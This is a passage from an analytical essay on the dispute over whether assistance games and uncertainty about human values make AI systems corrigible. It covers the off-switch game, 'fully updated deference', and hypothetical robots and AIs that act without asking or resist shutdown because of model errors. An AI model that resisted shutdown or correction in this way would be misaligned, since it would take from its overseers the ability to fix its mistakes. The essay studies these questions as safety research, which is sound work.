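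AssistanceZero also answers part of Shah's objection, because it keeps useful probabilities over an enormous number of goals. This was possible partly because a house can be described as a list of blocks. It also helped that the researchers knew the right house in every training game and could correct the network's predictions, but nobody has a similar set of correct answers for human values.

Shah's worry about learned programs remains. The assistant performed just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. This saves computation, but the network may or may not handle uncertainty the way the search did.

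None of these results shows whether the assistant would accept shutdown. Players can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so the human has no way to turn the assistant off. The assistant's response to corrections is encouraging but doesn't settle the question, because critics agree that an AI will listen while it still has something to learn. The researchers do warn of a related danger in a footnote. In one experiment they rewarded an assistant only for its own building, which they say might give it a reason to stop the human from acting.

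Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched a way to train language models in an assistance game, which they left for future work. A simulated user would get a task that the assistant can't see, and the two would exchange messages until the user ended the conversation. Another language model that knows the task would then judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain by asking questions when the task was unclear, and gain less by merely fooling the user. However, developers would still be rewarding behaviour during training, so they would face Shah's problem of not knowing what kind of program they had produced.

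### Which proponents can use the reply?

Russell can't claim that the idealised model was never meant to be built, at least not for the period from 2019 to 2025. The *AssistanceZero* paper, which he co-wrote, cites his book for the argument that assistance games "could form the core of a solution" to controlling superintelligent AI. That is more guarded than a promise of provably deferential machines, but it still presents the model as something to build on. CHAI (2023) announced an updated British edition of the book with a new afterword, and in 2026 Russell co-wrote a paper with Ananthakrishnan and colleagues on learning methods for repeated assistance games. His critics were right to treat the model as a proposal for real machines, though he can fairly say that the proposal they judged was unfinished.

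Hadfield-Menell can use the reply that the model was never meant to be built to defend what he said in 2021, but Carey published his objections in 2017, when the off-switch paper was recommending uncertain objectives as a route to "safer designs". Shah has the strongest claim to the reply, because he never expected the model to show people how to build advanced AI with deep learning, and he says plainly that nobody knows how to specify it correctly. But Yudkowsky was responding to Russell in 2022, and Shah's more modest reading can't show that Yudkowsky had misunderstood Russell.

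## Were the two sides arguing about the same claim?

The dispute over assistance games mixes five claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. The table shows who took which position and when, along with the conditions attached to many of the positions.

| Claim | Asserted | Denied | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncertain AI with a correct model has a reason to defer now | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016–17), if the person is rational; Russell (2017, 2022); Carey (2017), if her order is informative | Arbital (about 2017), if the AI can learn while running; Garber and colleagues (2025), in some cases where it knows things she doesn't | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), if the AI has other sources of information |
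| That reason lasts as the AI learns | Russell (2020 or later), who set no time limit | Milli and colleagues (2017); Arbital (about 2017); Yudkowsky (2022) | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), for a series of decisions |
| It survives errors in the AI's model | Milli and colleagues (2017), for a few kinds of error | Soares and colleagues (2015); Carey (2017); Yudkowsky (2022) | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017); Russell (2017) |
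| People still need the AI to defer once it knows what they want | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016–17), if people know facts that it lacks | Arbital (about 2017); Hadfield-Menell (2021); Shah (about 2022); Yudkowsky (2022) | – |
| The framework is a design for advanced AI | Hadfield-Menell (2016), in a talk; Russell (2019 to 2025) | Hadfield-Menell (2021); Shah (about 2022) | Carey (2017) |

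The two camps hardly disagreed on some of these claims. Nobody at CHAI claimed that an AI would generally still defer to people if its model had errors. Yudkowsky, Hadfield-Menell and Shah all accepted that people wouldn't need to correct an AI that had really learned what they value.

The off-switch paper also contained part of the critics' point about time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the robot's incentive to wait against the spread of its beliefs about the action's value. The incentive falls to zero as the spread does, whatever value the robot expects. They didn't apply this to a robot that learns over time, because their robot makes only one decision.

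People did contradict each other about whether an uncertain AI has a reason to accept shutdown today if it could learn more by staying on, and about whether the framework is a design for advanced AI. Proponents disagreed among themselves on the second question. The 2020 paper by Shah, Russell and others on the benefits of assistance games doesn't address corrigibility directly. One of its authors later said he saw no difference between assistance games and reward learning on this point, because the best policies for both would tend to avoid shutdown. Russell, however, wrote in 2020 or later that a robot in an assistance game will in general defer to human control.

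### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Some people call an AI corrigible if it defers whenever that serves the human's preferences, while others require it to accept correction even when its designers have built it incorrectly. In one forum debate, a commenter defined a corrigible system as one that is keen to update its beliefs based on what people tell it about how to achieve its goals. He insisted that nothing more was needed and was exasperated that people still called corrigibility an unsolved problem. Someone replied that he should read Arbital's definition. The two could have agreed about everything a Bayesian AI would do and still disagreed about whether it was corrigible.

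If the AI's model is right and the person has good judgement, the two meanings usually imply the same behaviour. They imply different behaviour when the designers make a mistake. The robot with the cupboards had a reason to wait for a rational person, because it gave a probability of 0.8 to a gain of 10 and 0.2 to a loss of 20. If a programmer types 20 where she meant −20, the robot expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 from acting. It expects that a rational person would let it act in either case, so waiting for one is also worth 12. If the person might stop it by mistake one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 11.88, and the robot clears the cupboards without asking.

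The off-switch theorem holds for both robots. It proves that the robot with the right numbers does better by waiting than by acting. For the robot with the typing error, it proves only that waiting loses nothing if the person is rational by the robot's own figures, and the real owner, who would reach for the switch in the bad case, is irrational by those figures. The theorem therefore shows that a robot with the right model defers when this serves its owner, but not that anyone could get the faulty robot to accept a correction.

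Hudson gives three reasons why a developer might want to change an AI's goal. The developer may have specified the goal badly, as when a chatbot meant to give answers users approve of flatters them. The AI may have learned the wrong lesson from its training examples. Or the developer's preferences may have changed, perhaps because AI has helped moral philosophers make progress. An AI in an assistance game can cope with changed preferences if its model allows for them. But if it has the wrong goal or has learned the wrong lesson, its designers need it to accept a correction that it may see as a mistake.

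Nayebi proved that neither kind of corrigibility guarantees the other, at least if serving the person means benefiting her on average. A car that always obeyed its toddler could satisfy the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. The AI that ran some of its file-deleting code without asking violated those conditions but left its user better off on average.

Another of Nayebi's results is compatible with the off-switch theorem because it depends on an error in the agent's reward function that the off-switch paper assumes is absent. Nayebi considers environments in which an agent can shut itself down, or can replace its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. He proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its total reward satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across these environments. But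 the environments also contain catastrophes that people consider bad and the agent's reward function scores above zero. In an assistance game with a correct model, the AI's utility is the person's, so it can't score a catastrophe this way.

### How each side described the other

Carey begins his critique by saying that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim uncertainty about values "provides an incentive toward corrigibility, as described by Soares et al." and makes an AI open to redirection insofar as redirection is valuable.

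Carey's reading is accurate about redirection, but it goes further than the paper's wording on corrigibility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that an agent's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about another actor's preferences and from the assumption that this actor chooses effectively according to them. They also wrote that their formulation "gives a natural way to create incentives to be corrigible", but they had just described corrigible agents as agents that allow themselves to be switched off. Carey's phrase "as described by Soares et al." adds the conditions on deception and subagents. This reading is understandable, since Hadfield-Menell had quoted the full definition in his talk.

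Carey also misdescribes the conditions of the off-switch theorem. He writes that earlier theorems "relied on strong assumptions about the rationality of the AI system" and so don't cover his games. He treats the off-switch theorem as a more specific version of a theorem by Milli and colleagues that requires the robot to have correct beliefs. But the off-switch theorem's strong assumption is about the human's rationality. The robot's beliefs can be badly wrong, as long as it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Carey's mistake doesn't affect his main example, because his faulty robot gives no probability to harm.

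Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were no more exact about MIRI's work. They write that Soares and colleagues found a robot can at best be indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Soares and colleagues actually made their agent indifferent to whether people pressed the button. The off-switch paper also calls the shutdown problem "essentially analogous" to a game in which the human presses the switch at random. The comparison reflects that Soares and colleagues' agent learns nothing about its utility from a press, but it omits the possibility of mistakes in the agent's normal utility function, which was one of the main reasons for wanting a button.

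The argument that Arbital criticizes also differs from the one in the off-switch paper. In Arbital's version, programmers tell the AI that they know something about its ideal target and expect to "optimize your ideal target better without you". The robot in the off-switch game considers only a single action and never compares its own work with what people could achieve without it, because shutdown is always worth 0. Arbital's version is more ambitious, since the AI must hand over the whole job. It is also easier to defeat, because an AI that learns what people know may well do the job better than they would.

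Later summaries broadened the objection. Astral Codex Ten presented Arbital's article as an attempt to convince CHAI that its "preferred AI safety agenda won't work". The article mainly makes the narrower claim that uncertainty about values doesn't create corrigibility. Earlier in 2022, a set of alignment research exercises had given fully updated deference as the reason CIRL doesn't solve the alignment problem, according to a forum post defending utility uncertainty.

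A commenter on that defence stated the critics' point more carefully. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write down a procedure that would learn the right values even from unlimited data, and they hope corrigibility will make such a procedure unnecessary. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about utility can't make it unnecessary, but it doesn't show that learning values is useless.

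One of the two people who wrote the 2022 post on the fragility of CIRL gave a fairer account of the dispute than most. He described CIRL and corrigibility as two extremes, with CIRL aiming to maximise human reward and corrigibility aiming to avoid ever doing the wrong thing, even if the model is misspecified. He thought that real systems would need some of both, and he regretted how often people in these debates had talked past each other. But he answered Carey's critique by saying that any method can fail if it is implemented wrongly. That is a reasonable defence of most methods, but people want an off switch partly as a safeguard against mistakes in implementing other parts of the system.

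### What recent papers say about the old result

*The Oversight Game* is a 2025 paper about a trained AI that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or check its work. A revised version says that CIRL creates incentives to remain uncertain, but this does not follow from the CIRL model. The robot with the cupboards expects a value of 4 if it must decide alone while uncertain, and 8 if it can learn the truth first, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to remove its uncertainty. If it had an incentive to remain uncertain, it would refuse to read the owner's diary even if reading it took no effort. Fully updated deference would then be much less of a problem, because the AI would have a reason to avoid finishing its learning.

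The mistake may come from confusing the robot with its designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advised designers not to make a robot more confident than the evidence justifies. A designer can follow this advice and still build a robot that has an incentive to become more confident by collecting evidence.

The 2025 version of *The Oversight Game* makes a related mistake when it describes learning the human's reward function as the robot's central objective in CIRL. The robot's objective is to maximise that reward, and it learns only as far as learning helps it do so. A robot that valued learning for its own sake might keep asking about the cupboards after the answers were no longer useful.

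The same version credits the off-switch paper with the insight that an agent will permit intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function. That is roughly right for the robot in the off-switch game, although a robot that is certain loses nothing by waiting for a perfectly rational person. It isn't true of agents in general, as the citing paper's own experiment shows. An AI trained to cross a grid of dirt paths and grass encounters lava that was absent in training. The AI and a simulated overseer then learn under a shared reward that subtracts 50 for a violation and 0.1 for each question or check. They learn to ask and check near the lava, and violations fall from about 15% to zero. This AI defers because someone wrote a penalty for unsafe actions into the reward, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about anyone's preferences.

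Hudson is more careful and makes clear that the AI must already be trying to maximise a human's utility. He writes that the off-switch paper shows such an AI will accept shutdown if it is unsure what that utility is. He leaves out the condition that the human is rational, but adds that the result can fail if information is incomplete.

Nayebi treats the off-switch game mainly as a setting for testing designs. In his introduction, he lists utility indifference and training on human feedback among earlier attempts at corrigibility, but not uncertainty about utility. He presents his own agent as "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could object that they had solved that game for a rational person in 2016. Nayebi's description makes sense only if corrigibility means meeting Soares and colleagues' conditions, which is how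 he defines it.

### Did the critics attack a straw man?

Carey criticized a claim that proponents had already made, so he was not attacking a straw man. The off-switch paper had already said that CIRL naturally leads to corrigible incentives. Its introduction says the results show "very generally" that the robot has a positive incentive not to disable its off switch, provided the human is not too irrational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also presented their game as a stand-in for situations involving many people and machines, deception and physical coercion. They suggested that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems together.

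Carey wrote that the theorems apply if the prior and the reward function are free of errors. He concluded that they are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can meet very demanding conditions. He didn't say that the theorems were false, or that the authors had promised they would hold despite programming errors, either of which would have been a straw man. The off-switch paper doesn't present the theorems as a substitute for a shutdown button. But in his talk, Hadfield-Menell had aimed for provable guarantees about people's ability to shut a system down, so the warning was relevant to what he hoped to achieve.

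Arbital was also criticising a claim that had actually been made. Its article objects to using moral uncertainty "to create corrigibility", which is very close to the phrase in "The Off-Switch Game" about creating incentives to be corrigible. By its 2017 revision, "The Off-Switch Game" had conceded that a robot might disable its switch and learn elsewhere. If the Arbital article came later, it was developing a point the paper had already accepted. But Russell continued to present the result without that limitation, so the objection was still worth making.

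Alexander's example of an AI with coloured paperclips is harder to defend. No proponent had suggested a prior under which people certainly want the universe full of paperclips, so the example is a straw man if it is meant to describe CHAI's proposal, as Russell thought it was. But Alexander was using this caricature to argue that an AI in an assistance game might resist shutdown, and Russell did hold the opposite view, which he defended in his reply.

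Whether it is fair to complain that CIRL doesn't solve the alignment problem depends on whose view is being criticized. The complaint is a reasonable reply to Russell, who co-wrote a 2025 paper presenting assistance games as a possible core of a solution. It would be a straw man against Shah, because he had said that assistance games were not a method for building a friendly AI.

### Did the proponents move the target?

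Proponents changed the claim under dispute if they withdrew it only after someone had criticised it. The revision of the off-switch paper is not clear evidence of this. Between November 2016 and the 2017 version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed their prediction that the robot would have no incentive to mislead people, and added the warning about other sources of information. Carey cites the 2017 paper, so these changes came before his critique. MIRI's researchers had objected to utility uncertainty in 2015, but for a different reason, that an AI would resist changes to its rule for learning. The published acknowledgements list only funders and institutions, so they contain no evidence that a critic prompted the changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues may have noticed the problem themselves.

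The case against Hadfield-Menell as an individual is stronger. In a 2016 talk, he presented a design for a corrigible agent. By 2021, after Carey's critique, he was calling assistance games an analytical tool and denying that they were a recipe for safe AI. This order of events fits the charge, but the first CIRL paper had already described the model as a formal definition of the alignment problem, so he had a more modest account available before Carey's critique. In 2021 he also attributed his caution to the limits of existing inference methods, and didn't say that critics had misread him. At most, he stopped making a claim he had once made in a talk, and his reasons may have had little to do with the critics.

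Russell withdrew none of his claims, so he can't have replaced the one in dispute. In 2025, three years after his exchange with Yudkowsky, he was still presenting assistance games as a possible core of a solution. But he made the exchange hard to follow by answering a point about corrigibility with a claim about benefit. When Alexander claimed that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would resist shutdown, Russell replied that people would probably be better off with such an AI than without it. He wasn't retreating, because he had long held both that an AI can be good for people and that it will defer to them.

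The charge fits Yudkowsky's behaviour better than Russell's. Yudkowsky narrowed his claim about what programmers can train an AI to do only after Russell objected to it, and he openly admitted that the objection was fair.

Shah never made Russell's promise, so he didn't need to withdraw it. He had already doubted Russell's route to advanced AI in his 2019 review of the book. The proponents as a group can still seem to have changed their claim if a critic combines Russell's promise with Shah's retreat.
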